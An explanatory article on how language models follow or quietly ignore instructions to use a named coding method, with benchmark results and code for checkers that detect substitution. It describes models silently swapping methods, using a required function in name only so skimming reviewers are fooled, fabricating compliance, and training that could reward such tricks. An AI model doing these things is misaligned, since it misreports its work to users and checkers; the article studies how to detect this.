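# Telling a language model which method to use, and when it uses another

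## What it means to name a method in a prompt

Most prompts to a language model describe a result, such as a function that sorts names or a proof of a theorem. Some also specify how to get it, by naming a function, library, algorithm, tool or proof technique. An instruction about how to do the task is called a method constraint. Models usually follow method constraints, but sometimes they return a working answer that uses a different method, often without mentioning the change.

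For code, a fairly sharp test shows whether an instruction concerns the result or the method. If two programs give the same output for every input, but one can obey the instruction while the other breaks it, the instruction constrains the method. Limits on speed or memory fall somewhere in between, since running the program shows whether it meets them, but many different methods could.

*SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt that requires a function to compute Fibonacci numbers with a for loop. The program uses recursion instead, meaning that the function calls itself. It passes every functional test but doesn't follow the instruction. The benchmark therefore scores each program twice. Unit tests check whether the outputs are right, and separate programs check whether the code follows the instructions. A combination of the two scores matched people's preferences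 between models better than either score alone. This is evidence that people care about more than the output, but only weak evidence that they care about the algorithm in particular, because half of the benchmark's 30 instructions concern coding style or documentation.

### Why people prescribe methods

Some reasons for naming a method have nothing to do with how well the program runs. A company that sells closed-source software may have to avoid libraries whose licences would require it to publish its own code. A teacher who sets an exercise on recursion gains little from a solution that uses a loop, even a correct one. A researcher who compares two algorithms needs each program to use the algorithm it is supposed to represent, because otherwise the results don't compare those two algorithms.

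A prompt about security can name a method to get results that nobody tests for. The Open Source Security Foundation's guide to instructions for AI code assistants (OpenSSF, 2025) recommends requiring "parameterized queries" for database access. These send a user's text to the database separately from the command, so the database cannot execute the text as part of the command. Code that pastes the text into the command returns the same rows for ordinary input, but a malicious string can change what the command does. The guide also bans the C function gets, which can write past the end of the memory set aside for its input, and running user input as code in Python. Balter and Wheeler (2025) announced the guide in *New OpenSSF Guidance on AI Code Assistant Instructions* and noted that much of the code in the models' training data is insecure, which is a reason not to leave the choice of method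 to the model.

House style is probably the most common reason to name a method in everyday programming. Teams write their conventions into an instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that AI coding tools read as standing guidance for the project. *Agent READMEs* (2025) classified the contents of 332 such files and found guidance on how to implement code in 70.8% of them and on testing in 75.9%.

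### Requirements, prohibitions and "use only X"

A prompt can contain a requirement ("use X") or a prohibition ("do not use X"). An answer meets a requirement by using X for the work in question, and meets a prohibition if X appears nowhere in it. A program that does nothing therefore obeys every prohibition but meets no requirement. A prohibition also leaves open which method to use instead.

"Use only X" prohibits alternatives to X but, strictly speaking, doesn't require X. For example, "use only the standard library" rules out every other library, including those the prompt's author has never heard of, but a program with no imports obeys it. The instruction also leaves unstated what kinds of things "only" applies to. If a prompt says "use only heapq", a Python module, it is unclear whether calling the built-in max() breaks the rule.

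In real projects, these forms come mixed with reasons, conditions and limits on where a method may be used. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, give a sample file with the rule "Do not import 'moment'; we are replacing it", where moment is a JavaScript library for dates. Another rule in the file restricts where a method may appear by letting only one folder import the database client. Mohsenimofidi, Galster and colleagues (2025), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software*, read 50 sections on conventions in AGENTS.md files and found direct orders, prohibitions and conditional rules, such as "If you need to use reflection, use ReflectionUtils APIs." (Reflection is code that inspects other code at run time.) They also found plain descriptions, such as a statement that the project follows the Linux kernel's style guideline. These contain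 no command, so the model has to infer that new code should match.

A rule can also contradict the code around it. Ghimire and Damian checked 184 rules about which parts of a project may import which, and confirmed that the code already broke 33 of them on the day developers wrote them. A model that reads such a project takes in both the rule and code that breaks it.

Many prohibitions seem to begin as corrections. In *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 99 practitioners who use AI programming environments, and 77.78% reported changing their rules to correct the AI's errors, typically by adding a negative constraint. In the projects' own histories, however, the most common reasons for a change were adding new context (29.35%) and enriching what was already there (26.22%). Developers may remember the irritating cases best, or the commit records may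 not show the irritation that led to a change.

### One task and five answers

In the prompt "Return the three largest numbers in a list, using heapq.nlargest," the result is the three largest numbers, and the method constraint is the requirement to use nlargest. This function is from heapq, the heap module in Python's standard library. A heap is a list arranged so that its smallest element is always at the front.

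The module's source code, a copy of which is in the LLVM compiler project, shows how the function works on a long list. It puts the first three numbers into a heap, then compares each later number with the smallest number in the heap. If the later number is larger, it replaces the smallest. At the end, the function sorts the three numbers left in the heap. The Python documentation's *heapq* page describes the result as equivalent to sorting the whole list in descending order and keeping the first three elements.

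The direct call does what the prompt asks:

```python
import heapq

def top_three(numbers):
    return heapq.nlargest(3, numbers)
```

The silent sort ignores the named function, and no accompanying text mentions it:

```python
def top_three(numbers):
    return sorted(numbers, reverse=True)[:3]
```

A disclosed substitution contains the same code as an undisclosed one, followed by a sentence such as "This version uses sorted() instead of heapq.nlargest, because the list is short."

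The idle import brings in the module and never touches it:

```python
import heapq

def top_three(numbers):
    return sorted(numbers, reverse=True)[:3]
```

The lookalike defines a function of its own under the required name:

```python
def nlargest(n, numbers):
    return sorted(numbers, reverse=True)[:n]

def top_three(numbers):
    return nlargest(3, numbers)
```

All five return [9, 9, 7] for the list [4, 9, 1, 7, 9, 2]. Finding out which one a model used therefore requires checking more than its output.

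Only the direct call complies. An answer complies when it uses the required method to produce its result, whether or not that result is correct. For example, a program that calls heapq.nlargest(2, numbers) complies with the method constraint but returns the wrong answer. The other four answers are substitutions, which solve the task with a different method. The disclosed sort is a disclosed substitution, so the user can accept it or ask again, while the other three are silent substitutions.

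The idle import and the lookalike are also cases of nominal use, in which the required method appears in the answer but does not produce the result. A call to heapq.nlargest whose result the program discards would be another. Nominal use is arguably worse for the user than using another method without saying so, because somebody who skims the code for "heapq" or "nlargest" will find it.

Whether an answer complies depends on how exactly the prompt names the method. An answer that builds a heap with heapq.heapify and pops elements off it would satisfy "use heapq" but not "use heapq.nlargest". A heap written by hand would satisfy only "use a heap". An answer can comply even if the function it calls uses another method internally. On a list of three numbers or fewer, heapq.nlargest itself calls sorted(), but an answer that calls heapq.nlargest directly still complies because it uses the function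 the prompt named.

The difference hardly matters for six numbers, but it can for long lists. According to notes in the source code, finding the 100 most extreme values among a million random inputs took about 1,007,751 comparisons, 0.8% more than finding the single smallest, while holding only 100 values in memory. But the Python documentation recommends sorted() when the number of values to return is large. Some substitutions are good engineering, and the user may well prefer them once the reply mentions them.

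Chat logs offer a rough parallel to the difference between disclosed and silent substitution. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Alves et al., 2025) examines programming conversations in which a user's request presupposed an ability that the assistant lacked, such as opening a web page. The replies ranged from explicit refusals, which were only a minority, to fabricated compliance. Among the most frequent misconceptions, refusals were rarest where compliance was easiest to fake. The conversations date from 2023 and 2024 and involve GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, so the proportions are weak evidence about current models. The cases also differ because those assistants could not do what the user asked, whereas a model that writes sorted() could have written heapq.nlargest.

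### How a language model writes code

A language model writes code as it writes any other text, one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of one; Anthropic's *Glossary* gives an average of about 3.5 English characters per token for Claude models. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the prompt and the text so far. The software picks one, appends it and repeats the step. After the word "return" in the example, both "heapq" and "sorted" are plausible continuations.

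The pick usually involves chance. Anthropic notes that identical inputs can produce different outputs even at the setting that removes most of the randomness. A model can therefore use the named method in one run and a different one in the next, so researchers report a compliance rate. They can count individual constraints or whole answers, and the two rates can differ widely. If every answer meets four of its five constraints, the rate is 80% by constraint and zero by answer.

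In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, which for a model that writes software includes a great deal of code. From this it learns that heapq.nlargest exists, and also what programmers usually write. Much of its ability to follow instructions comes from further training, called fine-tuning. This often uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank alternative answers and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they ranked higher. CSET's *How Developers Steer Language Model Outputs*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes fine-tuning as changing the types of output that a model is likely to produce. Roughly, training on code shapes the default method, which the model picks when the prompt names none, and training on instructions makes the model more likely to use a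 different one when asked.

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, run commands and edit a project over many steps. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's Codex. The model produces either a final message or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The surrounding software runs the command, adds its output to the prompt and queries the model again, until a final message ends the turn. The user's standing instructions come before the request in the prompt.

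With a coding agent, a user can prescribe the commands the agent runs while building a program as well as the library the program uses. But an unreported change of method is easier to miss, since the main product is a set of edited files and the user may read little beyond the closing message. Vendors do not always encourage such detailed direction. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* tells users of its coding agent, under the heading "Delegate, don't dictate", that they need not specify which files to read or which commands to run.

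### Two complaints from developers

The following cases are anecdotes. Neither developer counted how often the model obeyed, so they give no idea of a failure rate.

The developers of Canvas, a page-building tool for the website software Drupal, gave its AI a list of available libraries, intending it to use only those. In the issue report *AI continues to use unsupported React libraries while creating a component*, kunal.sachdev reported that the AI still imported dompurify, a library outside the list, when asked for a component to display unsafe HTML safely. The preview then failed to load because dompurify was not available to import, which made the substitution easy to notice.

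*Good LLMs Trained on Bad Code*, a November 2025 blog post by Garret Wilson, describes a case that is harder to spot. Wilson's instructions covered Optional, a Java container that either holds a value or is empty. They told the model to use a functional style and, except in exceptional circumstances, never to check isPresent() and then extract the value with get(). A checklist of recurring mistakes repeated the ban. Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's new model, nevertheless wrote code that checked isEmpty(), raised an error if the container was empty, and then called get(), which is the same logic with the test reversed. Wilson thought this met the letter of the ban but not its spirit, though a stricter reader could say that the rule named the wrong thing. The model was able to write the permitted form, since it produced a version without the problem once Wilson pointed it out.

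Wilson had also once asked an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, why it kept producing the pattern. The model attributed this to training data in which the pattern is extremely common. That may well be right, but the reply is generated text like any other, and it would read just as smoothly if the cause were something else.

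## How an instruction shifts the model's choice of method

Telling a model which method to use changes its answer only if it might otherwise have used a different one. The effect therefore depends on what the model does by default, which researchers can measure by leaving the instruction out of the prompt and counting how often the model uses each method.

### What models use when the prompt names no method

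*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for eight models. Four came from OpenAI and Anthropic (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku), and four had downloadable weights (Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-LLM). All eight date from 2022 to 2024, so the exact percentages may not hold for current models.

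To study libraries, the researchers took 525 Python tasks from BigCodeBench, a collection of programming problems with reference solutions. They left out any task whose description revealed an external library (one that does not come with Python) used in the reference solution. The prompt told the model to use at least one external library without specifying which, and each model answered every task three times.

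All eight models relied most on NumPy for numerical work, pandas for tables of data and Matplotlib for charts. In 35–45% of the tasks where a model imported NumPy, the reference solution did not use it. These imports were not necessarily mistakes, since the reference is only one way to solve the task. The prompt required an external library, which could have inflated the figure, but when Twist and colleagues removed this requirement for two of the models, use of the common libraries did not fall much and sometimes rose. Models rarely used newer alternatives. For example, they used pandas in 58% of computation tasks but never used Polars, which has similar functions.

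For programming languages, the researchers described five projects for which Python is a poor fit because speed or control over the hardware matters, such as a trading platform that must respond with very little delay. Each model wrote the initial code for each project 100 times. Python was the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project (58%). None of the 4,000 responses used Rust, a language designed for speed and memory safety.

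When asked to rank languages for the trading platform, seven of the eight models put C++ first and the other put Rust first. But when they wrote the code, seven of the eight mostly used Python. Models mostly used the language they had ranked first in only seven of the 40 combinations of model and project.

A small change to the prompt closed much of this gap. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-Coder to rank the best languages before choosing one, without naming any language themselves. GPT-4o-mini's trading platforms went from 100% Python to 100% C++, and 61% of its parallel processing libraries were now in Rust. A model can choose the same language almost every time by default and still switch easily, so the default rate alone doesn't show how hard it is to change the model's choice.

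Library choices changed less, at least with the wordings tested. Making external libraries optional, or not mentioning them, made little difference. The instruction "Use only the standard library unless strictly necessary" clearly reduced their use, but the external libraries still used came from the same familiar set.

### Measuring the effect of an instruction

The effect of an instruction to use method X is a difference between two rates:

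effect = rate of using X when told to − rate of using X when not told to

The compliance rate, which is how often a model uses a method when told to, can be high even if the instruction does nothing. It should be compared with how often the same model uses that method without the instruction, on the same tasks and with several runs of each prompt. GPT-4o-mini, for example, used Python for 96.8% of Twist and colleagues' benchmark tasks without any instruction about the language, so adding "use Python" could raise that figure by at most 3.2 percentage points.

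For a prohibition, the corresponding effect is the rate of avoiding a method when told to avoid it, minus the rate of avoiding it without that instruction. *Don't Say It!* (2026) measured both rates in the word game Taboo, where a player describes a target word without using certain obvious words. Google's small model gemma-3-4b-it produced acceptable descriptions 34.0% of the time when the prompt did not list the forbidden words and 91.2% of the time when it did. The effect of the ban was 57.2 percentage points. Most studies of code report only the rate with the instruction, so it is hard to tell whether a model followed the instruction or would have done the same without it.

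### A simple model of the shift

The following model is an illustration, with numbers chosen for convenience. The odds of a method are the probability that the model uses it divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 50% gives odds of 1, and a probability of 1% gives odds of 1/99. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Suppose that an instruction adds a fixed amount *b* to the log-odds of the required method:

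log-odds when told = log-odds when not told + *b*

If an instruction adds *b* to the log-odds that the model uses a method, it multiplies the odds by e to the power *b*. When *b* is 6, the odds are multiplied by about 403. A method that starts at a probability of 50% then has odds of about 403 to 1, or 99.8%. A method that starts at 1% has odds of 403 to 99, or only about 80%.

| Rate when not told | Rate when told | Effect (points) | Still uses another method |
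|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.97% | 10.0 | 0.03% |
| 50% | 99.8% | 49.8 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 97.8% | 87.8 | 2.2% |
| 1% | 80.3% | 79.3 | 19.7% |
| 0.1% | 28.8% | 28.7 | 71.2% |

With the same instruction, the model still uses another method in about one answer in 400 if it uses the requested method 50% of the time without the instruction, and in one answer in five if it uses it 1% of the time. The table also shows why it is better to report the rates with and without the instruction than just the difference between them. The difference is small in the top row because the model would have used the method anyway, and fairly small in the bottom row because the instruction usually fails.

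The assumption has some basis in the standard formula that turns a language model's score for each candidate token into a probability. In the basic version of that formula, adding 6 to one candidate's score adds exactly 6 to its log-odds. But an instruction doesn't necessarily change the scores so simply, and a method usually spans more than one token.

Evidence suggests that the starting rate matters, but also that the size of the shift varies. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) told a model not to use a particular word in reply to prompts that invited it to varying degrees, such as a question about the capital of France with "Paris" forbidden. The model used the forbidden word in 5% of samples when the word's probability without the ban was below 20%, and in 44% when it was at least 80%. If a typical word started at 10% in the first group and 90% in the second, the ban would have lowered the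 log-odds by about 0.7 and 2.4 respectively. The ban therefore seems to have had a larger effect on the likelier words, but not large enough to offset their higher starting probability.

*Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found a 9.3-point gap in compliance between constraints that opposed the model's usual method and those that did not.

The illustration also treats the choice of method as a single decision, while a long program may give the model many chances to revert to its default. If a program has ten such places and the model follows the instruction 80% of the time at each, independently, only about 11% of programs will use the required method throughout. The illustration also assumes that the model knows the required method well enough to use it. If it doesn't, a stronger instruction may only produce code that is broken or uses the method in name only.

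Very low starting rates are also hard to measure. If a model never uses Rust in a hundred runs, its true rate could still be nearly 3%, or it could be one in a million. A shift of +6 in log-odds would raise the first to about 93% and the second to 0.04%. Averages over many tasks can also mislead, because a model that uses a method 1% of the time overall may always use it on one task in a hundred and never on the others. Qwen-2.5-Coder wrote all its trading platforms in Python and all its system-level applications in C, so its average rate for Python doesn't describe either project.

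### Prohibitions leave the replacement open

When telling a model not to use one method makes that method less likely, the other methods become more likely as a group, but the one the user had in mind may not.

Suppose a model asked to return the three largest numbers would use sorted() 90% of the time, a handwritten loop 9% and heapq.nlargest 1%. These rates are made up. If an instruction not to use sorted() lowers that method's log-odds by 6, and the other two keep their relative proportions, the model will use sorted() about 2% of the time, the loop 88% and heapq.nlargest 10%. The instruction nearly eliminates sorted(), but a user who wanted heapq.nlargest gets it in only one answer out of ten. If the instruction "Use heapq.nlargest" raised that method's log-odds by 6, it would produce heapq.nlargest in 80% of answers, and giving both instructions would produce it in about 98%.

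*Compact Constraint Encoding* also reports that "use X" seems easier for models to follow than "do not use Y", presumably because a ban requires the model to suppress a method that the task has already suggested. That may be right, but a fair comparison is difficult. People seldom ban a method that the model would not have used, so most bans go against the model's default, while many requirements name a method it would have used anyway. Models could therefore comply with bans less often even if the wording made no difference.

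Banning a method in a prompt only makes the model less likely to use it, whereas software can completely block the relevant tokens as the model writes.

### Denial prompting

Banning a method is useful to researchers precisely because it forces the model away from its default without suggesting a replacement. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity*, turned this into a procedure called denial prompting, which works as follows:

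1. GPT-4 solves a programming problem.
2. In a separate query, GPT-4 reads the solution and lists the techniques it uses, choosing from a fixed list of 34 entries such as "for loop", "recursion" and "sorting".
3. The procedure picks one of those techniques at random, skipping any that it has already banned, and adds it to the problem under the words "DO NOT use the following techniques".
4. GPT-4 solves the problem again under the new ban, and the cycle repeats up to five times.

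The researchers applied this to 199 recent problems from the easiest level of Codeforces, a programming contest website, and called the resulting benchmark NeoCoder. In one problem, the program must split a list of numbers into pairs, which serve as the coordinates of points. The bans for this problem were, in order, for loops, if statements, while loops, sorting and tuples (fixed groups of values). Only 97 problems have all five bans, because the procedure sometimes had no techniques left to ban.

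They then gave the problems, with their accumulated bans, to several models, including GPT-4 itself. GPT-4 also checked each answer for banned techniques, while test cases checked whether the program worked. These are the results for GPT-4:

| Number of bans | Obeyed every ban | Correct | Correct and obeyed every ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 16.1% | 16.2% |
| 1 | 75.4% | 11.6% | 8.1% |
| 2 | 46.0% | 7.1% | 3.6% |
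| 3 | 33.0% | 5.2% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 26.1% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 14.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

(With no bans, the last two columns measure the same thing and differ only by rounding.)

Much of the fall from 75.4% with one ban to 14.4% with five comes from counting whole answers instead of individual bans. If GPT-4 had followed each ban 75.4% of the time, independently of the others, it would have followed all five in 24% of answers. The actual figure of 14.4% corresponds to about 68% per ban under the same assumption, so GPT-4's rate of following each ban fell by only about 7 percentage points as the bans accumulated.

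The gap between the last two columns is more relevant to substitution, since it consists of working programs that used a forbidden technique. These made up about 30% of the correct programs with one ban, half with two, and all with four or five. But the numbers are small. Judging by the percentages, there were about 23 correct programs with one ban and only two with five.

These scores are now mostly of historical interest. The researchers ran GPT-4 between December 2023 and April 2024, and even without bans it solved only about one in six of the easiest problems. Current models are far stronger. *CIFE* (2025) tested how well models follow coding instructions. It found that o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, held up as constraints were added, while GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B declined.

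NeoCoder also does not report how often GPT-4 would have avoided each technique without the ban, so the effect of the bans is unknown. GPT-4 would probably have avoided them rarely, because the procedure chose each ban from a solution that GPT-4 had just written. The other models faced bans chosen from GPT-4's solutions, though they may not have tended to use the same techniques. Llama3-70B solved more problems than GPT-4 with no bans (19.2%), but its score fell steeply once the bans began. Lu and colleagues suspect that its training data included Codeforces problems and solutions, which would help only while the memorized solution was allowed.

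Some combinations of bans may leave no reasonable solution. To check, Lu and colleagues counted how many of 30 correct human solutions per problem happened to avoid the banned techniques. With fewer than three bans, the human solutions did much better than GPT-4, so acceptable programs often existed. This comparison doesn't measure how much better people are at the task, because the human set contained only correct programs, written by people who had never seen the bans. With more than three bans, hardly any human solutions qualified either, so GPT-4's zeros there are hard to interpret.

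### Later versions of the procedure

Several later studies reused denial prompting without producing comparable new compliance rates. *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ran 17 models on NeoCoder but scored them only on the problems without bans. It also noted that NeoCoder's novelty measure, which counts techniques that no human solution used, can give broken code a high score simply because the code does not resemble a valid solution. *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues, 2025) used the accumulated bans on five open models to test whether methods for reducing false statements also affect creativity. These methods barely changed the share of programs that were both correct and compliant. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) applied denial prompting to practical problems that call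 for unusual uses of everyday objects.

The closest successor to NeoCoder is *CreativeBench* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). One part contains 551 Python problems with accumulated bans. As in NeoCoder, each new ban targets something in the previous solution. Unlike NeoCoder, *CreativeBench* keeps a new ban only if GPT-4.1 can then write a program that passes the tests and satisfies an LLM judge within a few attempts. This largely rules out impossible problems, but it also limits the benchmark to bans that GPT-4.1 could satisfy.

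Even so, Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model tested, solved fewer than 60% of the problems on its first attempt. This pass rate doesn't separate failures caused by ignoring a ban from those caused by ordinary bugs. Letting models reason before answering improved their results on the problems with bans, but hardly helped on the benchmark's other part, which requires combining ideas from different areas. In the Qwen2.5 family, larger models wrote more correct programs but departed less from standard solutions. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a stronger tendency to follow common training examples, but the larger models may have learned to make the smallest change that a ban allows.

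An example from Wang and colleagues shows how much choice a ban can leave the model. The task is to find the largest number of hamburgers that a given budget and stock of ingredients allow. The usual solution is binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible answers, but the prompt forbids it. The model instead started from an estimate and stepped down while the cost exceeded the budget, first in steps of a trillion, then in steps ten times smaller each round, down to one. The researchers present this as a new search strategy. One could also see it as a close relative of binary search that uses powers of ten instead of halves. On that view, the model obeyed the ban as worded but stayed close to the usual method.

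The method as they describe it also has a bug. Its starting estimate is calculated as if every extra hamburger required buying all its ingredients, so the estimate is always affordable and the stepping never begins. If a hamburger needs one piece of bread and one sausage, each costs 1, and the cook has ten pieces of bread, no sausages and a budget of 10, the estimate is five hamburgers, but the cook could make ten by buying ten sausages.

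## How to check that the required method was used

A test that compares outputs can't tell the direct call to heapq.nlargest from the silent sort, however many ordinary lists it tries. One marginal exception is a list containing NaN, a floating-point value that is neither larger nor smaller than any number, which can make the two answers differ because the methods compare elements in a different order. Another is a stream of numbers too long to fit in memory. The sort would run out of memory, but the direct call would not, because it holds only three numbers at a time. A handwritten loop that keeps the three largest numbers would also work, though, so this test can't show that the program called heapq.nlargest.

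To find out which method produced the output, a checker has to examine the program or observe it as it runs.

### Searching the text

The simplest check is to search the answer for the name of the method, but choosing the search term is hard. A search for "heapq" matches the unused import, and a search for "nlargest" matches the lookalike. A search for "heapq.nlargest" matches neither, but it also misses a compliant answer that begins with "from heapq import nlargest" and then calls nlargest(3, numbers).

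None of these searches distinguish a function call from a mention in a comment. If the search covers the whole reply instead of just the code, even the reply with the disclosed sort passes, because the sentence disclosing that `heapq.nlargest` was not used contains that name.

Checks for a prohibited method often risk false alarms. For example, a search for "sorted" flags a variable called unsorted_numbers and a comment about sorted input. It also misses numbers.sort(), which sorts the list but has a slightly different name.

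### Reading the syntax tree

A syntax tree represents a program's structure as a parser sees it. Python's ast module produces one from source code. Comments don't appear in this tree, and text strings have their own type of node, so a checker can't mistake either for a function call. The checker below first collects the names under which a program imports heapq or nlargest, then looks for a call that uses one of them:

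```python
import ast

def calls_nlargest(source):
    tree = ast.parse(source)
    modules, functions = set(), set()
    for node in ast.walk(tree):
        if isinstance(node, ast.Import):
            for item in node.names:
                if item.name == "heapq":
                    modules.add(item.asname or item.name)
        elif isinstance(node, ast.ImportFrom) and node.module == "heapq":
            for item in node.names:
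                if item.name == "nlargest":
                    functions.add(item.asname or item.name)
    for node in ast.walk(tree):
        if isinstance(node, ast.Call):
            f = node.func
            if isinstance(f, ast.Name) and f.id in functions:
                return True
            if (isinstance(f, ast.Attribute) and f.attr == "nlargest"
                    and isinstance(f.value, ast.Name)
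                    and f.value.id in modules):
                return True
    return False
```

This accepts the direct call, including versions that rename the module with "import heapq as hq". It rejects both sorts, the unused import and the lookalike.

It still makes mistakes in both directions. If a program sets pick = heapq.nlargest and then calls pick(3, numbers), it complies, but the checker rejects it because the call itself uses neither imported name. A more elaborate checker could follow such assignments, though not every name that a program might construct while running. The checker also accepts a call that never runs, or one whose result the program throws away:

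```python
import heapq

def top_three(numbers):
    heapq.nlargest(3, numbers)
    return sorted(numbers, reverse=True)[:3]
```

A check for a banned method has to cover every form the method can take. "Do not sort the list" rules out sorted(), the list method sort() and NumPy's sorting functions, which a checker can search for by name. It also rules out a hand-written sorting algorithm, which may have no recognizable name.

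### Recording calls while the program runs

Instead of looking for a call in the code, a checker can replace the required function with a wrapper that records each call and passes it on to the original:

```python
import heapq

calls = []
original = heapq.nlargest

def recorder(*args, **kwargs):
    calls.append(args)
    return original(*args, **kwargs)

heapq.nlargest = recorder
```

The checker then loads the answer, runs top_three on a test list and checks whether calls is still empty. It must install the wrapper before it loads the answer, because "from heapq import nlargest" imports whichever function is in the module at that moment. The wrapper records the indirect call through pick, which the syntax tree checker missed.

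A recorder only covers what happens during the test. If an answer uses heapq.nlargest for lists of more than 1,000 numbers and sorts shorter ones, the recorder logs no call in a test with six numbers. It also logs calls from other libraries, such as Python's Counter.most_common, which calls heapq.nlargest when the caller requests a fixed number of items. The recorder also counts the discarded call, since that call does take place.

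A coding agent's command log shows whether the agent ran the required tool, but not whether it used the result.

### A run-time ban can fail a compliant answer

A checker could also try to catch the silent sort by replacing Python's built-in sorted() with a function that raises an error. This works on the silent sort, but it can fail the direct call too, because nlargest itself calls sorted() on very short lists. The shortcut is in the module's source code, O'Connor, Peters and Hettinger's *Heap queue algorithm*, where n is the number of values requested and size is the length of the list:

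```python
if n >= size:
    return sorted(iterable, key=key, reverse=True)[:n]
```

On the list [4, 9, 1], the direct call therefore triggers the error from inside heapq, although the answer's code doesn't contain sorted(). Careful testers tend to include such short lists as edge cases. On the list of six numbers, the same answer passes, because the heap-based code finishes with the list's sort() method, which the ban doesn't affect. It also passes if a generator supplies the three numbers, because a generator has no length and nlargest therefore skips the shortcut.

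The module replaces some of its functions with faster C versions, which could bypass the ban. But nlargest doesn't seem to be one of them, since Python's developers removed it from the list of functions they test for in the C version.

It is safer to ban sorted() by redefining it only in the answer's own namespace, where Python looks up the names the answer uses. The heapq module has its own namespace, so it keeps the normal function.

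### Testing whether the result depends on the call

To catch the discarded call, the checker can make heapq.nlargest add 1,000 to each number it returns and see whether the final output changes. The direct call then returns [1009, 1009, 1007] instead of [9, 9, 7]. The answer with the discarded call still returns [9, 9, 7], so the call did not affect the output.

But an answer can depend on the call even if another method did the work:

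```python
import heapq

def top_three(numbers):
    return heapq.nlargest(3, sorted(numbers, reverse=True)[:3])
```

Here the program sorts the list, takes the first three numbers and passes them through heapq.nlargest. Changing what the function returns changes the output, so this answer passes. But because the function receives only three numbers, it takes its shortcut and sorts them again, and the program never builds a heap. A recorder would reveal the problem if someone thought to have the checker compare the arguments with the original list.

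The test can also reject a reasonable answer. A program might call heapq.nlargest, compare the result with a sorted copy, and return the copy if they differ. The altered result would differ from the copy, so the program would return the copy and its output would stay the same.

The table shows which checks accept each answer. The text search looks for "nlargest" in the whole reply.

| Answer | Complies | Output test | Text search | Syntax tree | Recorder | Altered result |
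|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct call | Yes | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Indirect call through pick | Yes | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Silent sort | No | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Disclosed sort | No | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Idle import | No | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
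| Lookalike | No | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Discarded call | No | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Sort, then nlargest | No | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

### Constraint checks in benchmarks

In *DS-1000*, Lai, Li and colleagues (2022) added method checks to a benchmark of 1,000 data science problems adapted from the question site StackOverflow. The six earlier benchmarks in their comparison used either output tests or measures of how closely an answer matched a reference solution. Lai and colleagues argued that output tests alone were insufficient. For example, when a user asks for efficient code, a program can return the right values with a slow for loop instead of a fast operation on the whole array.

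They therefore introduced "surface-form constraints", which require or forbid particular functions or keywords. These constraints apply to 19.4% of all the problems, 36.4% of the NumPy problems, and none of the problems for the charting library Matplotlib. Such checks have some of the same weaknesses as a text search. For example, a ban on the keywords "for" and "while" would not catch NumPy's vectorize function, which runs a loop internally.

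To measure how often their checks erred, the researchers reviewed 2,800 programs by OpenAI's Codex-002, 40 for each of 70 problems. Of the programs the checks accepted, 1.8% were wrong, and of those they rejected, 0.5% were right. Four problems had at least one wrongly accepted program, and four had at least one wrongly rejected. These figures cover output tests and surface-form constraints together, so they don't show how reliable the constraints were on their own. The programs also came from a 2022 model, and current models may make different mistakes.

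To reach this accuracy, five of the researchers spent about 1,200 hours in total building the benchmark, and they revised the checks until the checks rejected a set of programs known to be wrong.

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark that uses a simple program to check whether a model followed instructions. It has 541 prompts and 25 types of instruction, such as writing a minimum number of words, including a keyword or avoiding commas. None names a programming method, but the approach carries over to code, since a program can inspect code as text. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) credits IFEval with making verifiable constraints a standard way to test models.

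Checks on even these simple instructions can fail. If a prompt says to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake", a model may add the sentence in bold, and the asterisks that mark the bold text can make an exact search fail. Zhou and colleagues therefore reported a strict score and a loose one. The loose score accepts a reply if it passes in any of eight versions, which are the original and those made by removing the asterisks, the first line, the last line or any combination of these. The share of prompts on which GPT-4 followed every instruction was 76.89% under the strict score and 79.30% under the loose one. For Google's PaLM 2 S, the shares were 43.07% and 46.95%. The loose score can wrongly accept a reply, because removing a line may bring an overlong reply under its word limit.

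When a model writes Python code, it may put an explanation before and after the program, and a Python parser rejects the combined text as invalid. The checker must extract the code first, or it will fail responses just for including an explanation.

Many benchmarks have since extended the approach. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) lists several, including FollowBench, IFBench and ComplexBench, and notes that researchers also train models with verifiable rewards. In such training, an automatic check helps decide which answers to reinforce, so weaknesses in the check matter more. If the check accepts a discarded call, training could make discarded calls more common.

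### False alarms

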